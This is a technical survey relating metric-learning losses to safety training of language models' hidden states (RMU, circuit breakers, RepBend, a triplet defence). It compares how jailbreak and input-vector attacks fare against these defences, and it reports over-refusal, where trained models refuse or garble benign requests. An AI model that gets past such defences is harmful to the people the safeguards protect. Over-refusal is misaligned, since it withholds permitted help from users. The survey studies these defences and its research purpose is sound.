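# Failure modes of metric learning and whether they recur in safety training on hidden states

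## Background on learned distances and on the hidden states of language models

Metric learning trains a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar inputs far apart. Engineers use it for face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, and for retrieval, which finds the stored items nearest to a query. The training can fail in several well-known ways. For example, the network may map every input to the same point or learn nothing from most of its examples. Since 2024, some researchers have applied losses of the same family to the internal vectors of language models to make the models harder to misuse. These losses push the vectors for harmful text away from their original positions while keeping the vectors for ordinary text in place. This safety training may fail in the same ways as metric learning if the losses are alike.

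### Why face verification learns distances

An ordinary classifier has one output for each class, so its designers must know all the classes and have examples of each before training starts. Face verification meets neither condition. *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* (Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, 2005) describes the problem as having hundreds or thousands of categories, a few examples of each, and only some of the categories known at training time.

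They addressed this by training a network to compare photographs. The network turns each photograph into a vector, its *embedding*, and training moves embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart. Adding a new person then requires no new output. To check someone's claimed identity, the system embeds their photograph, measures its distance to the embedding of a stored photograph of the claimed person, and accepts the claim if the distance is below a threshold. Chopra and colleagues trained one such network on 96 people from one database and 187 from another, and tested it on 40 people who were not in the training data. They counted false accepts, where an impostor gets in, and false rejects, where the right person is turned away. Raising the threshold increases false accepts and reduces false rejects.

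A classifier can do part of this job indirectly if one discards its output layer and uses the layer beneath as the embedding. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) objected in *FaceNet* that one then has to hope the features carry over to new faces. Their system, built at Google, instead trains the distances themselves on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people, and describes each face with 128 numbers. Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Decidability-Based Loss Function* that classifier features are good enough for many tasks, including face recognition, but are not the best option where the distance itself matters.

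*Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance metric as a function that is never negative, is zero only between a point and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Learned distances often don't meet this definition. Two different photographs may share one embedding, which makes the distance between them zero, and many losses use squared distances, which can violate the triangle inequality. Learned distances are still meant to be shorter for pairs labelled similar and longer for pairs labelled dissimilar.

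### Pairs and triplets

A loss is a number that training tries to lower. The pairwise contrastive loss, in the form that Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, gave it, takes two inputs at a time. Let $D$ be the distance between their embeddings, and let $Y$ be 0 if the inputs are similar and 1 if they are dissimilar. Then

$$L = (1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\{\max(0,\; m-D)\}^2 .$$

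Only one term of the formula applies to each pair. For a similar pair, the loss grows with the distance between its members. A dissimilar pair adds to the loss only when its members are closer than $m$, the *margin*. With $m = 1$, a dissimilar pair at distance 0.6 contributes ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, and one at distance 1.2 contributes nothing.

Hadsell and colleagues compare the embeddings to masses joined by springs. The springs pull similar points together and push dissimilar points apart. The push is strongest when the points coincide and is zero once they are $m$ or more apart. Without the push, a network could bring the loss to zero by giving every input the same embedding.

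The triplet loss takes three inputs. The *anchor* is a reference example, the *positive* is one that should lie near it, and the *negative* is one that should lie far from it. In FaceNet the anchor and the positive are two images of one person and the negative is an image of someone else. Writing $d$ for the squared distance between two embeddings and $\alpha$ for the margin, the loss is

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; d(\text{anchor},\text{positive}) - d(\text{anchor},\text{negative}) + \alpha\bigr).$$

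The triplet loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least $\alpha$. In both losses, the margin is the gap beyond which the loss stops pushing points apart. This gap is the distance between two dissimilar points in the pairwise loss, and how much farther the negative is from the anchor than the positive in the triplet loss. The triplet loss therefore depends only on the difference between the two distances, not on how large they are.

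Schroff and colleagues preferred triplets because, they argued, a pairwise loss draws all images of a person towards a single point, while a triplet loss lets them spread out as long as images of other people stay farther away. This argument follows from the formulas, but they did not test the two losses against each other.

### Easy, semi-hard and hard negatives

FaceNet scales every embedding to length 1, so squared distances range from 0 (the same point) to 4 (opposite points), and it sets the margin at 0.2. Suppose the positive is at squared distance 0.5 from the anchor and the negative is at 0.6. The negative is farther away, as it should be, but only by 0.1, which is less than the margin. The loss is therefore 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training continues to move the positive closer to the anchor and the negative farther from it.

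If the positive stays at 0.5, a negative at 0.7 or beyond is *easy*. The loss is zero, so the network learns nothing from the triplet. A negative between 0.5 and 0.7 is *semi-hard*, as in the example, because it is farther from the anchor than the positive, but by less than the margin. A negative below 0.5 is *hard*, because the network places a picture of a different person closer to the anchor than another picture of the same person. A negative at 0.4 gives a loss of 0.3.

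Authors define these categories differently. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) calls every triplet in the right order easy, which would include the one at 0.6 even though its loss is above zero. Others use "hard negative" more loosely, for any negative that the current model places close to the anchor, including semi-hard ones. The label can change during training, so the same photograph can be a hard negative in the first hour and an easy one in the tenth.

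Most random triplets are easy. Images of different people tend to lie far apart already, as Silva and colleagues point out, so these triplets meet the condition without further training and contribute nothing. FaceNet therefore searches each batch of about 1,800 images for useful negatives, and it favours semi-hard ones because the hardest can disrupt learning early in training.

### Many positives and negatives at once

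Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare each anchor with everything else in the batch. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of anchor $i$, again of length 1. Let $P(i)$ be the set of other examples with the same label, and $A(i)$ the set of all other examples in the batch. The supervised contrastive loss for that anchor is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in A(i)} e^{\,z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}} .$$

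The inner product $z_i\cdot z_p$ measures similarity. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 minus half their squared distance. The fraction is the share of the anchor's total similarity that goes to one positive, and the loss falls as that share grows. The *temperature* $\tau$, which Khosla and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss weights the nearest examples. Moving the sum over positives from outside the logarithm, as above, to inside it lowered a network's accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark from 78.7% to 67.4%.

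Khosla and colleagues treat the triplet loss as a special case of their loss, with one positive and one negative. The match is approximate because their loss has no margin and so never reaches zero. The table applies both losses to the earlier triplet, with the positive at squared distance 0.5.

| Squared distance to the negative | Kind of negative | Triplet loss (margin 0.2) | Supervised contrastive loss (temperature 0.1) |
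|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | hard | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | semi-hard | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | easy | 0 | 0.13 |

Under the supervised contrastive loss, hard negatives exert a large push and easy ones a small push, without anyone having to search for the hard ones. The loss remains in use, and *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) restates it with a general similarity function in place of the scaled inner product.

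### Hidden states and the pairs that train them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write the computation as

$$h_0 = \mathrm{Emb}(\text{tokens}), \qquad h_l = T_l(h_{l-1}) + h_{l-1}.$$

The model first looks up a vector for each token. Each layer $T_l$ then computes corrections from the vectors it receives and adds them to those vectors. The *hidden state* of a token at layer $l$ is that token's vector after layer $l$ adds its correction. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's hidden states.

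A hidden state, like an embedding, is a vector that training can move, but the two are used differently. A face recognition system outputs embeddings for users to compare by distance. In a language model, later layers turn the hidden states into text, which is what can do harm, and nobody needs to measure the distances between them. A safety loss can therefore reach its target distances without making the model safer, if the later layers recover the harmful answer from the moved vectors. A photograph also has only one embedding, whereas an answer has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so a method has to choose which to use. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) applies its loss at layers 10 and 20, with the aim of disrupting a model as it begins a harmful answer.

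Simko and colleagues label each training example as harmful or benign, rather than by identity. They call a prompt and its response a harmful pair if the content violates the developer's rules and the response is a correct and informative answer, so a dangerous question followed by a refusal is not a harmful pair. A benign pair violates no rules. They drew 10,000 benign examples from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues on topics such as art, history and technology. They drew another 10,000 harmful examples from two collections that include jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards).

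Zou and colleagues had another model write the harmful requests and answers, then removed any that were too close in wording to their test questions. Their benign data combines UltraChat with XSTest, a set of requests for detecting exaggerated refusal. For Llama-3-8B, which was already trained to refuse, they added examples of refusals so that the new training would not undo that behavior. They apply the loss to the user's text as well as to the answer, so many ordinary words are labeled "harmful" because of the conversation they appear in.

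### Attack success rate and over-refusal

A safety-trained language model may answer a harmful request, which is like a false accept in a face recognition system, or fail to answer a benign one, which is like a false reject. Unlike the face recognition system, it usually has no threshold that an operator can adjust after training, so training largely fixes the balance between the two errors.

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge model. The rate therefore depends heavily on what the judge counts as a harmful answer. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, requires an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. An answer that only discusses the behaviour does not count, but an answer with warnings or code with errors can.

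Other judges apply different rules. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave eight automatic evaluators the same answers, which two Llama models had produced under the GCG attack. On the 520 answers from Llama-3-8B, the measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% with HarmBench's classifier to 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool. A human annotator put it at 5.0%. HarmBench's classifier and OpenAI's tool also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between the models. All eight evaluators agreed that a second attack, refusal-direction ablation, succeeded far more often than GCG. The human labels come from one person, but the disagreement among the evaluators does not depend on them, so differences of a few percentage points between studies with different judges mean very little.

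The choice of judge matters even more for models with retrained hidden states, because these models often produce garbled text when attacked. Simko and colleagues attacked the input vectors of a circuit-breaker model. The HarmBench judge scored the attack at 90%, and a second judge, StrongREJECT, scored it at 29%. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge tends to base its score on the opening words, even when the rest is nonsense.

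The rule for counting successes can change the reported percentage just as much. The same experiment tried six attack settings on each of 41 requests. Averaged over the settings, the HarmBench judge rated 39% of answers as successful attacks. The 90% figure comes from keeping only the most harmful of the six answers to each request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers state what they count as success and whether a percentage refers to single answers or to requests with at least one success among several attempts.

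*Over-refusal* means refusing a benign request or answering it incoherently. The definition includes incoherence because a model trained with these methods may produce gibberish instead of refusing when it mistakes a benign request for a harmful one. Zou and colleagues took 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a record of real conversations with ChatGPT, and checked the responses for refusal phrases and for high perplexity, a sign of improbable text. After training, the over-refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B, or from 11 requests to 31, and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B. Because the requests are a sample of everyday traffic, these rates are less informative about boundary-safe requests, which are benign but share words or a topic with harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process.

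### When a failure counts as recurring

A failure known from metric learning recurs in safety training if three conditions hold:

- **Mechanism.** The safety loss, or the way researchers choose examples for it, allows the same thing to go wrong for the same reason.
- **Symptom.** Somebody has observed the expected damage in a safety-trained model, whether in its hidden states or in its answers.
- **Link.** An experiment connects the two, for example by changing the suspected part of the loss, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the symptom changes with it.

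Finding the mechanism behind a failure is not enough to show that the failure recurs, because training may end before the mechanism does any damage. Zou and colleagues, for example, train for only 150 steps. A symptom can also have another cause, as when over-refusal rises simply because the benign examples covered too few topics. Experiments that link the mechanism to the symptom take more work, but Simko and colleagues ran some by retraining their model with individual terms of the loss removed. If a failure meets only one or two of these three conditions, we have to specify which in our verdict.

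## How safety training on hidden states became a form of contrastive learning

RMU, circuit breakers, RepBend and a triplet defence are four methods from 2024 and 2025 that make language models safer by moving their hidden states. Each method starts with two copies of the same model. Training adjusts one copy, using the hidden states of the other, the *frozen reference model*, as a fixed reference.

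Only the triplet defence came out of metric learning. RMU and circuit breakers grew out of research on reading and editing a model's internal vectors. The idea for RepBend came from activation steering, which adds vectors to a model's hidden states while it runs. Simko and colleagues linked circuit breakers to metric learning in 2025 by arguing that the circuit-breaker loss is a version of the pairwise contrastive loss from 2006, and they proposed a triplet loss as its successor.

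In the formulas below, $h$ is a token's hidden state in the frozen reference model, and $h'$ is the same token's hidden state at the same layer in the model being trained. The subscript $B$ stands for benign text and $H$ for harmful text. Before training, $h' = h$ for every token.

### RMU: one random target for all harmful text

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, as a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Averaged over tokens, its loss is

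$$L = \|h'_H - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h'_B - h_B\|^2 .$$

The vector $u$ has length 1 and random, non-negative entries. The researchers draw it once and keep it fixed, so training pulls the hidden state of every harmful token towards the same point, $c\,u$. The constant $c$ sets how far that point lies from the origin. In their experiments, longer vectors in the early layers were difficult for later layers to process, which is what they wanted for harmful text. The other term is the *retain loss*, which pulls each benign hidden state back towards its original position.

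Both terms in RMU's loss therefore pull states toward a target, much like the similar-pair half of the pairwise contrastive loss, and no term pushes states away from anything. The formula does not include the harmful states' original positions, so harmful states leave those positions only because the random target happens to lie elsewhere.

The researchers computed the loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. They used biology papers and passages from GitHub as harmful text, and Wikipedia articles as benign text. They had also collected benign text about biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the benign text was very different from the harmful text, since similar text could reteach the model the same knowledge.

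They tested the result with multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, on which guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on biosecurity and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. These figures measure what the model can recall when asked directly, not how often attacks succeed.

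Later variants changed the target. Adaptive RMU, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, keeps the random direction but scales the target to the length of the original hidden state. The same paper also tests a version in which each harmful state has its own target, a fixed distance from the original state in a random direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with one that represents truthfulness. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still unlearned the hazardous material, and they also scored higher on a standard test of truthfulness. The choice of target for harmful states can therefore affect more than what a model forgets.

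### Circuit breakers: away from the original direction

Zou and colleagues wanted a loss that did not depend on a random target. RMU required a lot of tuning of $c$, and training did not converge when they used its loss in their own procedure for Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, training converged and gave a lower average attack success rate over six attacks than their final method (2.8% against 7.0%), but the model became worse at following instructions.

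Their final loss uses the original harmful state as something to move away from:

$$L = c_s\,\max\bigl(0,\;\cos(h_H, h'_H)\bigr) + c_r\,\|h_B - h'_B\| .$$

The term with the cosine is the *rerouting loss*. When the new harmful state points in the same direction as the old one, the cosine and the loss are both 1. The loss falls to 0.5 at an angle of 60 degrees and to zero at 90 degrees. It stays at zero for larger angles, so it does not push the vector any further. The retain loss is the same as in RMU, except that the distance is not squared.

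Despite its name, the rerouting loss does not specify a destination for the hidden state. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and any direction at right angles to the original satisfies the loss equally well. The loss also does not constrain the vector's length, because the cosine depends only on direction.

The two weights change during training. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$c_s = \alpha\Bigl(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Bigr), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

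For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 (5 for Mistral-7B) and trained for 150 steps. The rerouting weight starts at almost 10 and the retain weight at almost 0. Halfway through they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training thus focuses first on breaking the harmful states and later puts more weight on preserving the benign ones. The low retain weight does little damage at the beginning because the benign states have not moved yet. The two losses can still differ in influence when their weights are equal, because the rerouting loss can never exceed 1 while the retain loss has no upper limit.

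Zou and colleagues use LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. They apply it to layers 0 to 20, and training takes only 20 minutes on one GPU.

Llama-3-8B refuses most harmful requests, so it rarely enters the hidden states that the loss is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from some harmful examples and kept only the harmful answer, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the benign examples. Without these refusals, the rate would have been 0.6%, but the model would have lost some of its general ability.

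### How close the loss is to the one from 2006

Simko and colleagues derive their claim by choosing a distance and a margin. Take the old and new hidden states of one harmful text as a dissimilar pair, and define the distance between them as

$$D = 1 - \cos(h_H, h'_H).$$

This *cosine distance* is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. With a margin of 1, the part of the contrastive loss that pushes dissimilar pairs apart becomes

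$$\max(0,\; m - D) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 1 + \cos(h_H,h'_H)\bigr) = \max\bigl(0,\;\cos(h_H,h'_H)\bigr),$$

which is the rerouting loss. The old and new hidden states of a benign text form a similar pair, and the retain loss pulls them together.

The algebra is right, but it starts from a simplified version of the 2006 loss. Hadsell and colleagues square the hinge $\max(0, m - D)$, and Simko and colleagues leave the square out. With the square, the rerouting loss would be $\tfrac12\max(0,\cos)^2$. Both versions reach zero at 90 degrees and stop pushing the new state away from the old one there, but they push with different strength at smaller angles. The table gives the slope of each loss as the angle between the old and new states grows.

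| Angle between old and new state | Slope with plain hinge (circuit breakers) | Slope with squared hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| above 90° | 0 | 0 |

The plain hinge pushes hardest just before the right angle and then stops abruptly, whereas the squared hinge fades out. The springs of Hadsell and colleagues instead push hardest when two points coincide. The difference comes from the cosine, which makes the slope zero for both hinges at an angle of exactly zero. Training starts at that angle, so small rounding errors presumably get the harmful states moving.

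The losses also measure distance differently. Hadsell and colleagues use Euclidean distance for both similar and dissimilar pairs, while circuit breakers use Euclidean distance for benign text and cosine distance for harmful text. Doubling a hidden state's length without changing its direction therefore incurs a large loss for benign text but doesn't affect the loss for harmful text. In the original loss, the pull and the push act on the same distance and can balance each other, whereas in circuit breakers they act on different distances, related only by the weights $c_s$ and $c_r$.

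A smaller mismatch is in the retain loss, which Simko and colleagues write with a squared distance, as in the 2006 loss, while the algorithm of Zou and colleagues uses a plain distance. A squared distance pulls weakly on a state that has moved only a little, while a plain distance pulls equally hard however little the state has moved.

Departures like these are common in practice. According to BAIR's *ContrastiveLoss*, a documentation page for the software library Caffe, the library's first implementation used $m - D^2$ instead of Hadsell and colleagues' $(m-D)^2$. For a margin of 1 and a distance of 0.6, that gives 0.64 instead of 0.16. Circuit breakers still belong to the same family as the 2006 loss, but results that depend on that loss's exact shape need not apply to them. In both, a label determines whether the loss pulls or pushes, and the push ends at a margin.

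### One text seen by two models

Safety training differs from Hadsell and colleagues' method more in its pairs than in its formula. Hadsell and colleagues pass two different images through two copies of a network that share the same weights, so both embeddings move during training. In one experiment they paired each of 6,000 images of handwritten digits with every other, which gave 30,000 similar pairs and about 18 million dissimilar ones.

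In circuit breakers, each pair consists of a text's hidden state in the frozen reference model and the same text's hidden state in the model under training. The method never compares different texts, so 6,000 texts would give 6,000 pairs at each layer and token position. "Similar" and "dissimilar" also change meaning. A pair is similar if the text's hidden state should stay as it was, and dissimilar if it should change.

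The circuit breaker loss can reach its minimum even when a harmful text and a benign text share the same hidden state. Suppose that hidden states have only two dimensions, and that the harmful text starts at (1, 0) and the benign text at (0, 1). If training moves the harmful state to (0, 1), the rerouting loss is zero because the new state is at right angles to the old one. The retain loss is also zero because the benign state has not moved. Simko and colleagues point out that circuit breakers have no loss term that separates harmful states from benign ones, and none that gathers the harmful states together.

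Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so an exact coincidence is unlikely. The example still matters because many failures of metric learning come from how a loss arranges different inputs relative to each other. For circuit breakers, any such arrangement is a side effect, because the texts influence each other only through the weights they share.

### RepBend: harmful states that attract each other

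Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, added a comparison between texts. Their loss has four terms:

$$L = \tfrac12\|h'_B - h_B\| \;-\; \alpha\,\|h'_H - h_H\| \;-\; \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The term with ½ is a retain loss. Its benign text includes harmful requests followed by a refusal, so it also preserves the model's existing refusals.

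The term with $\alpha$ pushes the hidden states of harmful answers away from their original positions. It uses Euclidean distance, where circuit breakers use the cosine. It has no margin, so the loss keeps falling as the distance grows, which can make training unstable. The re-implementation in *HARC* (2026) squares the distances in both terms, so the push gets stronger the farther a state has moved.

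The term with $\beta$ compares different texts with each other. The set $A$ contains the new hidden states for several harmful requests, some followed by harmful answers and some by refusals, and $\overline{\cos}(A)$ is the average cosine over all pairs in the set. Because of the minus sign, training turns all these states towards a common direction. Yousefpour and colleagues want that direction to be one of refusal. The loss does not specify this, but the retain loss keeps the refusals roughly where they were, so the harmful answers should move towards the refusals more than the refusals move towards them.

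The KL term uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the two models' next-word probabilities on benign text. Unlike the retain loss, which constrains the model's hidden states, this term constrains its output.

RepBend is therefore the earliest of the four methods to relate one harmful text to another, but only by pulling them together. It still has no term that pushes harmful and benign texts apart. Using 1,000 prompts of each kind, Yousefpour and colleagues nevertheless found that the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts were farther apart after training, particularly in the later layers. This separation must have arisen indirectly, for example because the push moved the harmful states far from everything else.

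### The triplet defence: comparison with an average

Simko and colleagues turned the pull between harmful texts into a pull towards an average. The two are closely related. Take $n$ vectors of length 1, and let $r$ be their average cosine with the direction of their mean. The average cosine over all pairs is then

$$\frac{n r^2 - 1}{n-1}.$$

For 16 vectors, raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average over pairs from 0.2 to 0.8. Turning every pair of vectors towards each other has the same effect as turning every vector towards the mean.

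Let $\bar h'$ be the mean of the new harmful states in the current batch. The triplet defence uses it twice:

$$L_H = \max\bigl(0,\; d(h'_H, \bar h') - d(h'_H, h_H) + m_H\bigr),$$

$$L_B = \max\bigl(0,\; d(h'_B, h_B) - d(h'_B, \bar h') + m_B\bigr).$$

In the harmful triplet, the anchor is the new hidden state of a harmful text, the positive is the batch mean of the harmful states, and the negative is the text's own original state. Training pulls the anchor towards the other harmful states and away from where it started. In the benign triplet, the anchor is the new state of a benign text, the positive is its original state, and the negative is the batch mean of the harmful states. The formula for $L_B$ follows the paper's algorithm, not its numbered equation, which has a harmful state in place of the anchor in the distance to the negative. This looks like a misprint, since the benign text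 would then not be compared with anything harmful.

The full loss is $0.5\,L_B + 0.4\,L_H + 0.9\,\mathrm{KL}$, where KL has the same role as in RepBend. Simko and colleagues apply it to layers 20 to 31 of Llama-3-8B for 1,100 steps. The distance $d$ mixes Euclidean and cosine distance, and the margins are 1,500 for harmful text and 500 for benign text. Cosine distance is at most 2, so only the Euclidean part can satisfy margins of that size.

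Suppose a harmful state is 300 from the batch mean and 1,600 from its original position. The loss is 300 − 1,600 + 1,500 = 200, so training continues. If the state moves to 1,800 from its original position while staying 300 from the mean, the loss reaches zero and stops pushing it away, whereas RepBend would keep pushing.

The benign triplet allows more drift than a retain loss, which would penalise any movement. If a benign state is 600 from the harmful mean, it can drift up to 100 from its original position before $L_B$ rises above zero. Simko and colleagues accept some drift on purpose, because they want the model to make the same predictions on benign text and do not need the vectors to match exactly. That leaves the KL term to protect the model's ordinary behaviour.

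Comparing texts through a mean requires fewer comparisons than comparing them individually, but it can miss individual pairs that are too similar. A benign state can be close to one harmful state but far from the average of sixteen, in which case $L_B$ is zero and the two stay close together. In FaceNet, by contrast, the negative is a photograph of a particular person, so the loss can act directly on the pair that the network confuses.

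| Method | Benign hidden states | Harmful hidden states | Comparison between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | pulled to their original positions | pulled to one fixed random point | none |
| Circuit breakers | pulled to their original positions | pushed from their original directions, up to 90° | none |
| RepBend | pulled to their original positions | pushed from their original positions without limit; pulled towards each other | harmful with harmful |
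| Triplet defence | pulled to their original positions; pushed from the harmful mean | pushed from their original positions; pulled to the harmful mean | harmful with harmful, and benign with harmful, through the batch mean |

### Attack success rates

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on HarmBench requests under nine attacks and with no attack. Across these ten settings, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Without the no-attack setting, the averages after training are 10.3% and 4.1%. The HarmBench classifier judged the answers, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. They do not state how many requests the averages cover. The most successful attack on the retrained Mistral-7B was PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request and succeeded 23.3% of the time. Scores on MT-Bench, a test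 of conversation and instruction-following, hardly changed.

Some of this protection is available without moving any hidden states. Zou and colleagues used the same training examples to build probes, small classifiers that read the hidden states and stop the answer if they detect harm. They set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many harmless requests as circuit breakers did. Over five settings on Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate was 14.3% with the better of two probes and 11.2% with circuit breakers, compared with 80.6% for the original model. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 6.8%, 3.1% and 32.6%. The attacks did not target the probes specifically, so the probe results are probably too favourable.

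Yousefpour and colleagues compared three of the methods on eight sets of attacks, also using the HarmBench classifier. They trained their own models with RMU and circuit breakers, and tested the published circuit-breaker models as well.

| Average attack success rate over eight benchmarks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6% | 34.0% |
| RMU | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 19.2% | 8.6% |
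| Circuit breakers, published model | 11.7% | 8.0% |
| RepBend | 3.2% | 3.1% |

RepBend has the lowest rates on both models. The two rows for circuit breakers use the same method but differ by more than seven points on Mistral-7B, so the results depend heavily on the training run. RMU trained successfully on Llama-3-8B here, although Zou and colleagues could not get its loss to converge. However, it lowered the model's average score on eight tests of general ability from 67.1 to 54.8.

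Simko and colleagues compared their triplet defence with the published circuit-breaker and RepBend models on Llama-3-8B. They attacked each model with GCG and REINFORCE-GCG, which change the wording of the request, and with an attack that changes the input vectors. The table gives each attack's success rate, first according to the HarmBench judge and then according to StrongREJECT.

| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG | GCG | Attack on input vectors |
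|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5% / 40.0% | 31.3% / 18.8% | 100% / 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% / 3.8% | 2.9% / 1.4% | 90.2% / 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% / 6.3% | 2.9% / 0% | 73.2% / 39.0% |
| Triplet defence | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 65.9% / 12.2% |

The paper gives the number of requests as 80 for each of the two wording attacks and 41 for the attack on input vectors, where the best of six attempts counts. The GCG rates for the defended models fit 70 requests better than 80, because 2.9% is 2 out of 70 and 1.4% is 1 out of 70. These rates are too low to distinguish the defences, but the REINFORCE-GCG results differ more. According to the HarmBench judge, REINFORCE-GCG succeeded on 11 of 80 requests against circuit breakers, 9 against RepBend and none against the triplet defence. Under the attack on input vectors, the StrongREJECT rates correspond to 12, 16 and 5 requests out of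 41, in the same order. A variant of the triplet defence that also trains on adversarially generated examples reduced the 5 to 2.

On Mistral-7B, the triplet defence's advantage is less clear. Under the attack on input vectors, StrongREJECT counted 14 successes against the triplet defence and 17 against circuit breakers, while the HarmBench judge counted 40 and 35, respectively.

RepBend's results also depend heavily on who ran the attack. Yousefpour and colleagues measured a success rate of 3.3% for an attack on the input vectors of Llama-3-8B. Simko and colleagues ran their own version of this kind of attack with the same HarmBench judge. Their success rate averaged 24.5% over six settings and was 73.2% when they counted the best attempt for each request. A low rate from a single attack setting is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

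Circuit breakers and RepBend are still standard baselines, for example in *RefusalGuard* (2026) and *HARC*. Their settings do not always transfer to newer models. *HARC* found that the settings for Llama gave only weak protection on Qwen-2.5-7B, and had to raise $\alpha$ to 32, the number of steps to 500 and the batch size to 64.

None of the comparisons between published models isolates the effect of the loss, because the models also differ in training data, layers and number of steps. Simko and colleagues came closer with their retraining experiments. When they removed the batch mean from both triplets, so that no text affected the target of another, their model resembled circuit breakers, and the attack on input vectors succeeded on 9 of 41 requests according to StrongREJECT. Restoring the pull of harmful states towards their mean reduced this to 3. Also adding the push between benign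 states and the harmful mean, which completes the triplet defence, raised it to 5. GCG succeeded on 5, 1 and 0 requests against the same three models, according to the HarmBench judge. Gathering the harmful states together seems to account for most of the improvement, and the experiments do not show that separating them from the benign ones adds anything.

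## Collapse of every input to one point

A network has collapsed totally when it gives every input the same embedding. All distances between embeddings are then zero, so a face recognition system built on the network would accept every impostor. Networks trained with the triplet loss have collapsed in this way, even though the loss pushes dissimilar inputs apart, which should prevent collapse, and a collapsed network never reaches zero loss when the margin is positive.

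### Zero gradient at a loss above zero

Let $a$, $p$ and $n$ be the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative. While the triplet loss is above zero, it equals $\|a-p\|^2 - \|a-n\|^2 + \alpha$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2(n-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = 2(p-a), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial n} = 2(a-n).$$

Each training step moves an embedding against its gradient, so the positive moves towards the anchor and the negative moves away from it. In a collapsed network, $a = p = n$, so both distances are zero and the loss on every triplet equals the margin, which is 0.2 in FaceNet. All three gradients are also zero. The loss can change the network's weights only through these gradients, so training stalls.

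The collapsed state is not a minimum, because moving only the negative a small distance $\varepsilon$ away from the shared point lowers the loss to $\alpha - \varepsilon^2$. But the gradient on the negative is then only $2\varepsilon$ long, or 0.002 at a distance of 0.001, so a nearly collapsed network recovers very slowly. *REFINE* (2026) proves that the gradient of InfoNCE, a relative of the supervised contrastive loss, also vanishes at exact collapse, where all similarities are identical.

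A flat spot does harm only if training reaches it, which depends on the triplets. Collapse lowers the loss on every hard triplet and raises it on every semi-hard one. In the earlier FaceNet example, the loss would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 on the hard triplet and rise from 0.1 to 0.2 on the semi-hard one. A network that trains only on hard triplets can therefore lower its loss at first by shrinking all its distances.

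### Unsquared distance

Without the squares, the gradient on the negative becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial n} = \frac{a-n}{\|a-n\|},$$

which has length 1 however close the two points are. At a distance of 0.001, the push is 500 times as strong as with squared distance. Exact collapse is still a problem, because the fraction is then 0/0 and the software has to substitute some value. If it substitutes zero, training stalls as before.

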